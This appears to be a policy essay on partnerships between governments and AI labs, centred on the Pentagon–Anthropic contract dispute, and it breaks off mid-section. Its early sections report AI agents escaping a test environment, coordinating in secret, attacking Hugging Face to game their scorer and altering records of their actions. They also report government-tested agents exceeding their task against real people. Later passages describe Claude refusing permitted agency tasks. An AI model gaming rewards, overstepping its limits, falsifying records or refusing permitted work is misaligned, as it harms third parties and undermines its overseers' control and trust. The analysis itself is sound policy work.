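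The best defence against this kind of capture is for the state to have its own experts. CAISI and AISI can check some of what companies tell officials. In July they published a joint test of a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so officials did not have to rely on American labs to tell them how strong the competition was. Their estimate was very uncertain because it came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. Both bodies also still depend on the labs for access to unreleased American models.

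### Premise 3: Labs need the state to judge and contain some dangers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the incident in August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the reports.

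OpenAI had given the agents problems from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, some of which may have been impossible, and let some of the agents use far more computing power than its customers can. The agents turned a file-sharing system into a message board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged some 70,000 messages. They soon worked out how to produce the answer to any problem without solving it, but they worried that the automatic scorer would catch them. About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Some also altered records of what they had done. This was an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its trainers never intended.

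The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July. It had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

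The attack shows that a leading lab could not contain its own models, without showing that a government would have done better. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the cause was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its makers intend) as of security. Guards and security clearances do little about a model's aims. The outside help that OpenAI (2026) named also came from private organizations: the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood.

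AISI, a government tester, had a similar failure. In August it disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. It paused its riskiest tests, and the NCSC helped it tighten security with live monitoring and stricter controls on internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. The episode is modest evidence that state expertise helps with containment, and clear evidence that government testers can also lose control of agents.

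Labs also struggle to judge how dangerous their models are. In August OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most serious level in its safety framework. Intelligence agencies know things about real attackers that a lab does not, and the NCSC used its expertise to review the security design of Zero Energy. But a private company, SpecterOps, helped AISI build the test, and Irregular assessed Astra on its own. Outside testers clearly help, but it is harder to say how much that depends on their working for a government.

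The risk of theft is the strongest support for this premise. Aschenbrenner thought a private company probably could not withstand a full Chinese espionage campaign, and two years later Gekker and colleagues also concluded that the highest level of security needs government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* goes further and claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. Outsiders cannot check that claim, and no lab appears to have confirmed a theft of frontier model weights in 2026. Even perfect security would not keep these abilities out of other hands for long if open-weight models stay only months behind.

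State protection also brings secrecy, which could silence independent critics. METR and Redwood could study the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. But OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, and its own report left out the prompt it had given the agents. If the tests had been part of a classified programme, the public might have learned nothing. METR now wants independent researchers to investigate the worst incidents, or at least to review the companies' investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

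Belfield suggests strong protection for whistleblowers, open debate inside the project, and oversight by Congress and the courts. These measures would help, but none replaces a published report by outsiders. A government could also give independent researchers security clearances, though it could revoke the clearances of researchers whose findings it disliked.

### Premise 4: Accountable governments decide on the use of force

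Both sides of the 2026 dispute accept this premise in some form, and Amodei did so even as he refused the Pentagon's terms. Altman said that unelected company leaders should not have as much power as an elected government. Aschenbrenner compares letting a chief executive control superintelligence to letting one command the nuclear arsenal.

This argument addresses the danger of powerful companies but not of a powerful government. Aschenbrenner feared that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government without the cooperation of the lab's employees, because AI would have taken over most of their work. The same reasoning applies to a president. Aschenbrenner relied on courts, constitutional checks and generals who refuse illegal orders to restrain the government. But generals can restrain a government by refusing only because it needs people to carry out its orders,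 and sufficiently capable AI would reduce that need. Belfield ranks a national project as the easiest of his three options to misuse, including against democracy at home.

Both writers propose checks. Aschenbrenner wanted Congress involved and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He noted that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project. Belfield thinks allies and companies would restrain the United States because they could withdraw. But he expects the US government to make the final decisions, with the computing clusters on American soil under American guard. An ally that withdrew would probably have to leave the models behind.

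One can accept the government's authority over force without requiring every engineer to help exercise it. OpenAI said it would not ask employees to work on Pentagon projects against their wishes. That accommodates engineers who object to doing military work directly, but those who train a general-purpose model contribute to all its uses, including classified ones they will never hear about. The OpenAI and Google employees who supported Anthropic in court evidently cared about more than their own assignments. Labs could tell job candidates how the military may use their models, although secrecy limits how much they could say.

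The same point applies to companies. An elected government may have the sole right to decide whether to go to war, but that right does not oblige every supplier to sell it whatever it wants. A lab can accept the fourth premise and still decline a contract.

### Premise 5: Buying at arm's length is not enough

An ordinary purchase leaves some needs unmet. A lab that cannot see how the Pentagon uses its model, as Anthropic could not, cannot spot failures and fix them quickly. OpenAI tries to solve this in its agreement by keeping its models in the cloud, where it runs and updates its own safeguards, and by giving its engineers with security clearances a role in the work. This goes well beyond selling a product, but it is still a contract that OpenAI says it could end if the government broke the terms.

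The earlier premises support different kinds of cooperation. Better cyber defence requires testing models before release and quickly sharing information about software flaws. Protection from foreign spies may require secure sites and counterintelligence. Government control over the use of force requires only that officers make the decisions, which they can do with a model the government has bought. None of this requires the labs to merge, and a government could improve cyber defence without taking on the other two. The argument therefore shows that the government needs more than a simple purchase, but it does not establish that the government needs the project Aschenbrenner described.

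Evidence from 2026 tends to favour narrow arrangements. AISI's tests of OpenAI's models produced public results that defenders could act on within days, while OpenAI kept control of the models.

Deeper ties could also weaken foreign trust in the labs. A hospital in Germany or a ministry in India may hesitate to depend on a lab that works closely with American intelligence, and the June order showed that Washington could cut off foreign users overnight. Belfield worries that a rival government would see a secret national project as preparation for a surprise attack, and respond with sabotage or threats.

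Belfield proposes bringing in allies. A plan that several governments and companies must accept is harder to keep secret, and the partners could show rivals edited versions of their safety assessments without giving away any advantage. Allies have some leverage to demand a place, because the Dutch company ASML makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. Belfield thinks they could even start a rival project without the United States, but he calls this a poor second choice, partly because East Asian allies depend on American defence. AISI's access to OpenAI's models shows that an allied government can examine American AI on a small scale, though the companies can still end that access.

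### The same partnership under two governments

Imagine that a lab trains its models at a site guarded by government security staff. Its engineers help the military use the models, officials see the test results first, and the government has the final say on lawful military uses. Now imagine the same partnership under a government you trust, and then under one you don't.

The first two premises hold under both governments, because AI is just as powerful and just as expensive to build whoever is in office. But the government's dependence on the lab, which is a weakness to fix under a government you trust, becomes a safeguard under one you don't, because the lab can refuse to supply something that the government cannot make for itself.

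The third premise holds only in part under a government you distrust. Foreign spies are just as dangerous, and information about their methods is just as useful to the lab. But guards who can keep spies out can also keep out the lab's own managers, and physical control of the site might let officials take the models and remove their safeguards.

Whether the fourth premise still holds depends on why you distrust the second government. If you dislike its policies but expect it to obey the courts and leave office when it loses an election, it is still accountable and the premise still applies. If you expect it to ignore the courts or use AI against its opponents, the premise gives it no authority. Altman's position assumes the first case. He said OpenAI would not switch off its models over a lawful military decision it disagreed with, because it trusts the government's authority. When asked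 whether OpenAI could itself become a supply chain risk after a dispute over what is legal, he said he was worried about it.

The fifth premise supports less collaboration with the distrusted government. Joint testing and sharing software flaws still make sense because either side can stop and outsiders can see many of the results. A government-run site is much harder to justify because the lab could not easily leave it.

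In practice, a lab can't choose to work only with a government it trusts. On Gekker and colleagues' timetable for reaching the highest level of security, a partnership that began now would continue past the 2028 presidential election. A lab should therefore accept only terms it could live with whether or not it trusts the government, and above all it should be able to leave with its models.

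## Who decides how a military may use a model

A lab that is free to leave a partnership still has to agree with the government on what the military may do with its model while the partnership lasts. The Pentagon and Anthropic argued mostly about contract wording, but what a contract permits doesn't determine what a model will actually do.

The "any lawful use" clause and Anthropic's red lines, or use restrictions, are both contract terms. The clause permits every lawful use, while the red lines prohibit some lawful uses. Safeguards are technical measures, such as refusal training or filters, that limit what the model does regardless of what the contract permits.

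A model may refuse work that its terms of use allow, or do work that they forbid. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) because the agency was using the commercial version, according to the record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Nobody had forbidden the CDC to do that work, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Likewise, the Pentagon could win the right to "any lawful use" and still receive a model that refused lawful tasks. On classified networks, Claude could carry out two uses that Anthropic's terms banned, because the company had no technical means of stopping them. The government's lawyers made a related argument to Judge Lin, saying that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude in advance, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon.

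### Why a contract has to say who decides

The economist Oliver Hart built much of his work on the fact that no contract can cover everything. The parties cannot foresee every situation, and they cannot always prove to a court what happened in the ones they did foresee. In a 1986 paper, Hart and Sanford Grossman distinguished specific rights, which are listed in a contract, from residual rights of control, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The asset's owner holds the residual rights unless the contract assigns them to someone else.

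A general-purpose model is an extreme case of this because its uses are much harder to predict than those of a missile, whose buyer knows roughly what it is for. Claude can summarise a report, plan a supply route, write an exploit or rank targets, and the next version may do things that nobody considered when the contract was signed. A list of approved uses would be out of date within months. An "any lawful use" clause deals with this by giving the government the residual right to decide how to use the model, within the law. A use restriction returns part of that right to the supplier.

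Hart's theory also explains why each side might fight over this right before they disagree about any actual use. Suppose the Pentagon spends $50 million building a planning system around one lab's model, and the system is worth $80 million to the Pentagon with the model and nothing without it. If an unforeseen use then comes up and the lab has the right to refuse it, the lab can bargain for a share of the whole $80 million, because the Pentagon has already spent its $50 million. An even split would leave the Pentagon with $40 million, less than it spent. Officials who expect this will not build the system. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it gives the Pentagon a fair reason to want the residual rights.

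The lab has a similar worry. It spends money on a special version of its model and on staff with security clearances, and it puts its reputation behind the result. If the government can use the model for anything lawful, the lab may lose employees and customers over a use it had no say in, and a lab that expects this will invest less. Grossman and Hart advised giving control to the side whose investment matters more to the joint result. That is hard to apply here, because a classified AI system needs both a good model and a military willing to reorganise its work around it.

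A bigger limitation is that the theory is about how two parties can best share the gains between them, but the harm from a surveillance programme or a mistaken strike falls mostly on people outside the agreement. An arrangement could therefore be bad even if it suited both the Pentagon and a lab perfectly.

### The January 2026 directive

In the strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth claimed the residual rights in every AI contract. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to add the "any lawful use" clause. He also addressed how labs train their models, giving officials 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity" so that the department would not buy models with ideological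 "tuning".

Hegseth explained his hurry in the rest of the memorandum, where he described military AI as a race and told officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted troops to have the newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. He also set up seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons in hours rather than years. Defense One counted ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy was meant to remove.

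Hegseth also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, run by Michael's office, which can waive any requirement not set by statute. He told the department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum. These steps affect how much protection "any lawful use" gives, because some of the Pentagon's limits on AI are policies rather than laws.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

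Anthropic's public case rests mainly on *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which its chief executive published on 26 February. Amodei named the two exceptions as "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons". He defined the weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets", but he did not define "mass".

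Court papers describe the same exceptions slightly differently, as a ban on "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The differences could matter, because tracking foreign students in Chicago is domestic surveillance but may not be surveillance of Americans. A system that jams or disables drones without human approval might count as an autonomous weapon, but it would not usually be lethal.

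Amodei argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. His example was that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. In his emails to the Pentagon, he also raised a technical concern that Claude might gather more information about Americans than the user intended.

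Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons, that the models were too unreliable, applied only to the present. He called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and thought fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical too, but said the guardrails they need do not exist yet. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these weapons more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

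The two restrictions therefore have different justifications. The weapons restriction rests on a claim about Anthropic's own product, which the company knows best, and Anthropic could drop it if the models improved. The surveillance restriction rests mostly on a claim about what a democracy should allow. Anthropic has no special expertise there, though it can see sooner than most legislators what its models make possible. A reader could reasonably defer to the company on weapons and still think that Congress should decide on surveillance.

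Anthropic also said in March that its restrictions concerned "high-level usage areas" rather than operational decisions. The distinction is sound in principle, because a limit that both sides know in advance is different from a veto during a battle. It is weaker when the limit is vague, because someone then has to decide during an operation whether a planned use is allowed.

### The clause on bulk data

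By the end of the talks, surveillance seems to have been the harder of the two issues. In the internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei reportedly told staff that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He said this phrase covered exactly the scenario that worried Anthropic most. Amodei also attacked OpenAI and the Pentagon in the memo, and later apologised for it, so it is not a neutral account.

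Michael's email of 4 March supports part of it. *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the passage that follows the words "very close". In that passage, Michael said he had managed to remove the word "unlawful" from the section on bulk collection. This was a real concession, because a ban on "unlawful" bulk collection would have added nothing to the law. He asked for only one more change, to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with".

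The email does not include the rest of the clause. If both phrases referred to the law, "only as permitted under" could mean that a law must authorise the activity, while "in accordance with" could mean only that no law forbids it. Where Congress has not legislated, as with much purchased data, the first wording might block a use that the second would allow. Michael's email also suggests that by then he no longer saw autonomous weapons as an obstacle.

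### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that limits on military use should come from elected officials. Americans elect the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that writes the laws binding them. Congress can ban a type of weapon or surveillance for every agency and supplier, and voters can punish members who get it wrong. A company that writes its own ban into a contract makes a rule for the military that voters did not approve and cannot repeal. This matters more when there are few suppliers, because a restriction adopted by all three or four leading labs would bind the military almost as a law does. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News.

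Suppliers are also outside the chain of command. Officers swear an oath, can face a court martial and know the facts of a mission, while a lab's executives have no such duties and usually cannot see the classified information they would need to judge whether a use is justified. Executives also answer to investors, staff and foreign customers, and a later owner of the company might set different red lines. The most vivid example of this argument is Michael's disputed claim that the Pentagon would have had to telephone Anthropic for an exception.

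Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when lives depend on it. Courthouse News reported that the Pentagon feared restrictions built into Claude that the department could not monitor, and cited tasks the model had already refused for the department and the CDC. Training a model to avoid one kind of task can make it refuse similar ones. A model trained to avoid autonomous killing might refuse to help with a legitimate air defence plan, and commanders might not find out until an attack. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told reporters that dropping the restrictions would stop Anthropic "from jeopardizing critical military operations", according to Common Dreams.

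This is a good argument about safeguards, but it has much less force against the contract terms that Anthropic was defending. A sentence in a contract cannot make a model fail in battle. Only training could cause the failure that the Pentagon described, and the Pentagon's own tests of each new model give it a chance to catch that. (The D.C. Circuit found the worry about training reasonable enough to uphold one designation, while Judge Lin rejected the other.)

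The Pentagon has denied wanting either of the forbidden uses, and Parnell called the claim that it did a "fake" narrative "being peddled by leftists in the media". If the denial is true, the restrictions would limit the Pentagon little in practice, and Amodei said that neither had yet slowed the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon could still have reasons to object. Accepting two exceptions from one supplier encourages others to add their own, and military lawyers would then have to check each model's conditions before anyone used it. If the exceptions were vague, officers would probably also avoid lawful uses close to the forbidden ones.

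The Pentagon's original complaint went beyond these two uses. In February Axios reported that the Pentagon was pressing the labs to allow all lawful purposes in weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations. Hegseth's pace-setting projects depend on these uses. A ban on weapons design would shut a supplier's model out of Open Arsenal, and a broad ban on battlefield uses would shut it out of Agent Network. The complaint is strong against a standard commercial usage policy, but it was weaker against Anthropic by the end, because the company had given up most of its restrictions. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from RedState, an outlet friendly to the administration, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed.

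### What American law allows

The strength of the Pentagon's appeal to the law depends on how well the law protects people. On surveillance, the main protection is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which generally requires a warrant for a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. The court did not say whether the government could buy similar records. Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers sell that data to anyone who pays.

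The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic in court, argued in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that no statute stops agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it used purchased phone location data without warrants because it did not think *Carpenter* applied to purchases. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it.

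Foreign intelligence has its own rules. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. Section 702 of the act lets agencies target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and they inevitably pick up some of those foreigners' conversations with Americans. A Pentagon manual forbids the department's intelligence units to collect information on Americans solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and protest, but it treats information that the public can buy as publicly available.

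Most of these rules govern how an agency obtains information, and they put fewer limits on what it can work out by combining information it already holds. For decades the cost of analysts' time provided some protection that the law did not, because no agency could afford to have people study the movements of millions of ordinary citizens. Capable models remove that limit without any change in the law. Amodei's factual claim about the gap is therefore well founded, whatever one thinks of his remedy.

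The government's own lawyers decide first what counts as "lawful." Courts can correct them, but people who do not know an agency is watching them find it hard to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but added references to particular laws.

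No American statute bans autonomous weapons in general. The main rules come from Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in urgent cases. Some systems are exempt from the reviews, including those that defend bases and crewed ships from sudden attack under human supervision.

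Officials have not agreed on how to apply these terms. Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and called for updated definitions. Whatever the definition, the international law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain.

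| Use | US law and Pentagon policy | Anthropic's restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretapping people inside the United States | Generally needs a court order | Add little |
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Allowed, with rules on Americans' data | Allow it |
| Buying and analysing location data on millions of Americans | No general ban | Forbid it |
| A weapon that selects and attacks targets with no human involved | Allowed, usually after senior review | Forbid it |

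The restrictions add most in the third row, where no law addresses the use. In the fourth row, they also make the protection more durable. Because Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, Hegseth can rewrite it at any time, and his Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive it. A contract term lasts until it expires or both sides agree to change it. If the contract said only "any lawful use", the Pentagon could drop its promise of human judgment whenever it chose.

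### Bought location data

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence unit buys a month of phone location data for an American city. It asks a model to list everyone who spent time near an army base on the day of a protest, and then to find where each of them sleeps. Under "any lawful use", whether this is allowed depends on the unit's purpose. Its own manual forbids the collection if it only wants to monitor the protest, but its lawyers may well approve if it says it is protecting the base from spies. Most people on the list would be harmless, and none of them would find out.

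Anthropic's restriction is clearer here, because sorting through a whole city's movements to identify protesters looks like mass domestic surveillance. But suppose the unit already suspects one foreign intelligence officer and uses the same data to find whom he met. The model has to search the same records of thousands of Americans, for a purpose that Amodei said he supports. It is unclear whether "mass" refers to the size of the dataset or the number of people the search is about. A better clause would have covered the search itself, for instance by allowing queries about named suspects and forbidding queries that build profiles of people whom nobody suspects.

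Anthropic has the stronger position on substance in the location case. The law has a gap, and the people who would be harmed cannot see what is happening, so they cannot use elections to correct it. A contract is still a poor way to fix the problem, because Anthropic's red line applies only to Anthropic's model, and an agency that wants the analysis could run it on another one.

### Interceptors and target lists

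An incoming missile may leave a defender only seconds to respond. Air defence systems such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun can find, track and fire at missiles on their own, while a person supervises and can stop them. Directive 3000.09 exempts many such defences from senior review because waiting for human approval could mean losing the ship.

The Pentagon and Anthropic have given conflicting accounts of Anthropic's position on missile defence, and the public record does not settle who is right. In February the Washington Post reported a defence official's account of a meeting. According to the official, Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said that it had agreed to allow missile defence. Michael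 has since said, in a post that thezvi quotes, that 15 witnesses heard Amodei say he would consider an exception.

If Michael's account is accurate, his complaint is reasonable, because nobody can renegotiate a contract while a missile is in the air, when a delay would do the most harm. It is unclear whether Anthropic's definition covers missile defence, since an interceptor automates "selecting and engaging targets" but a supervisor who can stop it is still in the loop. The remedy is to exempt defensive systems from the restriction in writing before anyone needs them, which seems compatible with both the Pentagon's principle and Anthropic's. Today's language models would also be an odd choice for the last few seconds of an interception, because specialised software does that job faster and more predictably.

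Human approval can also be a nearly useless safeguard. Suppose a model reads intercepted messages and drone footage and produces a list of 200 targets, and an officer signs it after spending a few seconds on each name. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons does not apply, because a person has made every decision. The use may also satisfy Directive 3000.09, which treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only the targets an operator has chosen.

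Batt (2026), in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight*, argued that human approval of AI-assisted strikes was already cursory. She wrote that Israeli officers in Gaza had approved targets chosen by AI within seconds, sometimes checking only that the target was male, and that US forces were approving strikes in Iran with Claude's help in much the same way. Batt is a lawyer at the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, and her claim that these strikes were war crimes remains an allegation. The US military says that humans make the final decisions. Both accounts could be true, because Batt objects to how little scrutiny goes into those decisions.

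Both positions have a weakness when a model supplies target lists. "Any lawful use" includes the law of war, which requires attackers to take feasible precautions to check their targets, but nobody outside the military can easily see how long an officer spent checking. Anthropic's restriction requires a human to be involved but doesn't specify what that person must do. By Anthropic's own reasoning about reliability, a model too unreliable to attack people by itself is also too unreliable to supply lists that officers sign without checking. Drew Cukor, the original architect of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI to find targets, told Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*, that the Iran war would force a review of where the human belongs in the process. A useful rule would probably set a minimum time or amount of evidence for each target, and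 the military is better placed than a software company to write it.

### Starlink over Crimea

In September 2022, Ukraine made an emergency request for SpaceX to activate Starlink, its satellite internet service, in the waters off Crimea, where Ukrainian sea drones were about to attack the Russian fleet. Elon Musk refused and said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch coverage off, but then corrected himself because coverage had not been on in that area.

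Starlink is the best real example of what the Pentagon fears. During the war in Ukraine, Elon Musk, an unelected executive, decided whether an operation could go ahead. He acted on his own fear of Russian escalation, a risk that elected governments with access to intelligence were better able to assess. He later said that he would have switched the service on if the US president had ordered it, but no such order came.

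Hart's theory predicts this outcome. SpaceX owned the satellites, and no agreement gave Ukraine or the United States the right to decide about Crimea, so SpaceX kept the residual right. The Pentagon signed a contract for Ukraine's Starlink service in June 2023.

But Musk's refusal differs from Anthropic's restrictions in ways that help Anthropic's case. Musk decided on a single operation as it was about to happen, and Ukraine could not have known his answer in advance. Anthropic's two exceptions covered types of use and were in its terms from the start. The lesson of Starlink is that suppliers should not make unpredictable decisions during a war. That is a reason to write limits down early and precisely, and to refuse any limit that the supplier would have to interpret at the last minute.

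### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company's own review found evidence to support parts of the report, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had cut off a unit of the Israeli defence ministry from some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work in Israel.

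Here Microsoft overruled the military of an elected government, on almost the same grounds that Anthropic gave. Anyone who thinks Microsoft was right cannot also hold that suppliers to elected governments should never make such decisions. One fair reply is that the Israeli government was not accountable to most of the Palestinians whose calls the unit intercepted, because they could not vote in Israeli elections. But if accountability to the people affected is what matters, a secret surveillance programme aimed at Americans would also be only weakly accountable, because voters cannot punish a government for surveillance they have never heard of.

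Microsoft's red line worked only because the company could switch off services running in its own data centres, and because journalists with inside sources reported what the military unit using them was doing. Microsoft said it had not looked at the unit's content. The unit had reportedly moved its data elsewhere before Microsoft acted. On a classified American network, Anthropic could not have switched Claude off, and anyone who told a journalist how it was being used would have risked prison.

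## The case for offering every lab the same terms

A government that dislikes one lab's limits can buy from another lab, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Anthropic with OpenAI. A lab that expects this has an incentive to drop its limits before a rival does. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. That might remove the incentive, but the result depends on what the terms contain and who writes them.

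### Four kinds of standard terms

People use "standard terms" for four different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open offer | The government, perhaps after bargaining with one lab | The government and each lab that accepts | The government, for future contracts |
| Shared floor | The labs | The labs that join | The labs, or any lab that leaves |
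| Procurement clause | A purchasing agency | Every supplier whose contract includes it | The agency |
| Statutory limit | Congress | The government, whatever model it uses | Congress |

OpenAI asked for an open offer, which each lab could accept or decline. Unless the government promised otherwise, it could still make side deals with labs willing to concede more.

A shared floor is a minimum standard that the labs promise each other to keep. OpenAI wrote that several other frontier labs generally share its red lines, but labs can hold the same view without promising one another anything. Hegseth's January order to put "any lawful use" in every AI contract works much like a procurement clause, though it was an instruction to his own officials.

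A statutory limit applies to what the government does, whichever product it uses. If Congress barred agencies from building profiles of Americans out of purchased data, the ban would hold whether an agency used Claude, a free Chinese model or software it wrote itself.

### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI published two paragraphs of its contract, added two sentences on 2 March, and described the rest in its own words. In several places, that description contains stronger promises than the published wording.

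OpenAI's three red lines rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system, which scores citizens on their behaviour. Anthropic had only the first two. But OpenAI's contract allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", with exceptions that are narrower than the red lines. The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, so the ban might not cover an autonomous weapon that had passed the directive's senior review. The exception for high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that already require human approval.

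The contract also requires the department to follow certain laws and orders, including the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333, which sets the basic rules for American intelligence agencies. The department already had to obey all of these, but listing them makes a violation a breach of contract, which would allow OpenAI to terminate the agreement.

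OpenAI argues that another benefit of the contract is that it refers to today's laws and policies, so the present standards would still apply if the government relaxed them later. The published wording only partly supports this. A sentence about testing weapons gives the date of Directive 3000.09, 25 January 2023, but the surveillance laws have no dates. Neither does the phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy", which determines when a human must be in control. If Hegseth rewrote the directive, the Pentagon could argue that the new version applied.

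OpenAI relies at least as much on running its models only in the cloud and keeping them off edge devices, such as the computers inside drones. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. This is true of a drone that has to keep working when it loses its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a network. The more dependable advantage of the cloud is that OpenAI can monitor how its models are used. It says it can check for itself whether anyone crosses its red lines by running and updating classifiers, automatic filters that screen requests and answers. Anthropic could not monitor Claude this way on classified networks.

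OpenAI also says that it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and will not supply a model without them. This may be its most valuable term, but the published contract wording does not grant it. It could also conflict with the permission for all lawful purposes. If a classifier blocked a lawful request to analyse intercepted calls, OpenAI could cite its discretion and the Pentagon could cite its right to every lawful use. The published wording does not settle who would win.

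OpenAI engineers with security clearances will help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". OpenAI does not explain whether any of them could stop a use or only observe it. If they saw a violation, secrecy rules would keep them from telling the public and probably most of their colleagues. Their presence would mainly make OpenAI more likely to learn that it had grounds to leave.

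### The March amendment on surveillance

The original contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. That wording did not prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which drew on Axios' reporting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published the new wording and quoted Altman conceding that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

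The first new sentence bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The second records the department's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with purchased personal data.

In the earlier example of bought location data, the amendment appears to forbid asking a model to find where protesters sleep, because that looks like deliberate tracking. The original wording probably did not forbid it. But "U.S. persons" normally means citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student on a visa would have no protection. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also exclude information about Americans that a model gathers while doing something else, which was one of Amodei's worries.

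It is less clear how the opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", affect the rest of the first sentence. The Pentagon could argue that they limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. OpenAI could reply that this reading would make the reference to purchased data nearly pointless, because no general law stops agencies from buying it. OpenAI's reading seems better, because courts usually try to give every phrase some effect. But OpenAI could have avoided the ambiguity by leaving the opening words out.

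OpenAI also said the Pentagon had promised not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, use the service, and that serving them would take "a new agreement". Altman wrote on X that it would take "a follow-on modification to our contract" (Townhall, 2026). A modification sounds like a smaller step, and the public might never hear about it.

### Whether Anthropic refused the same deal

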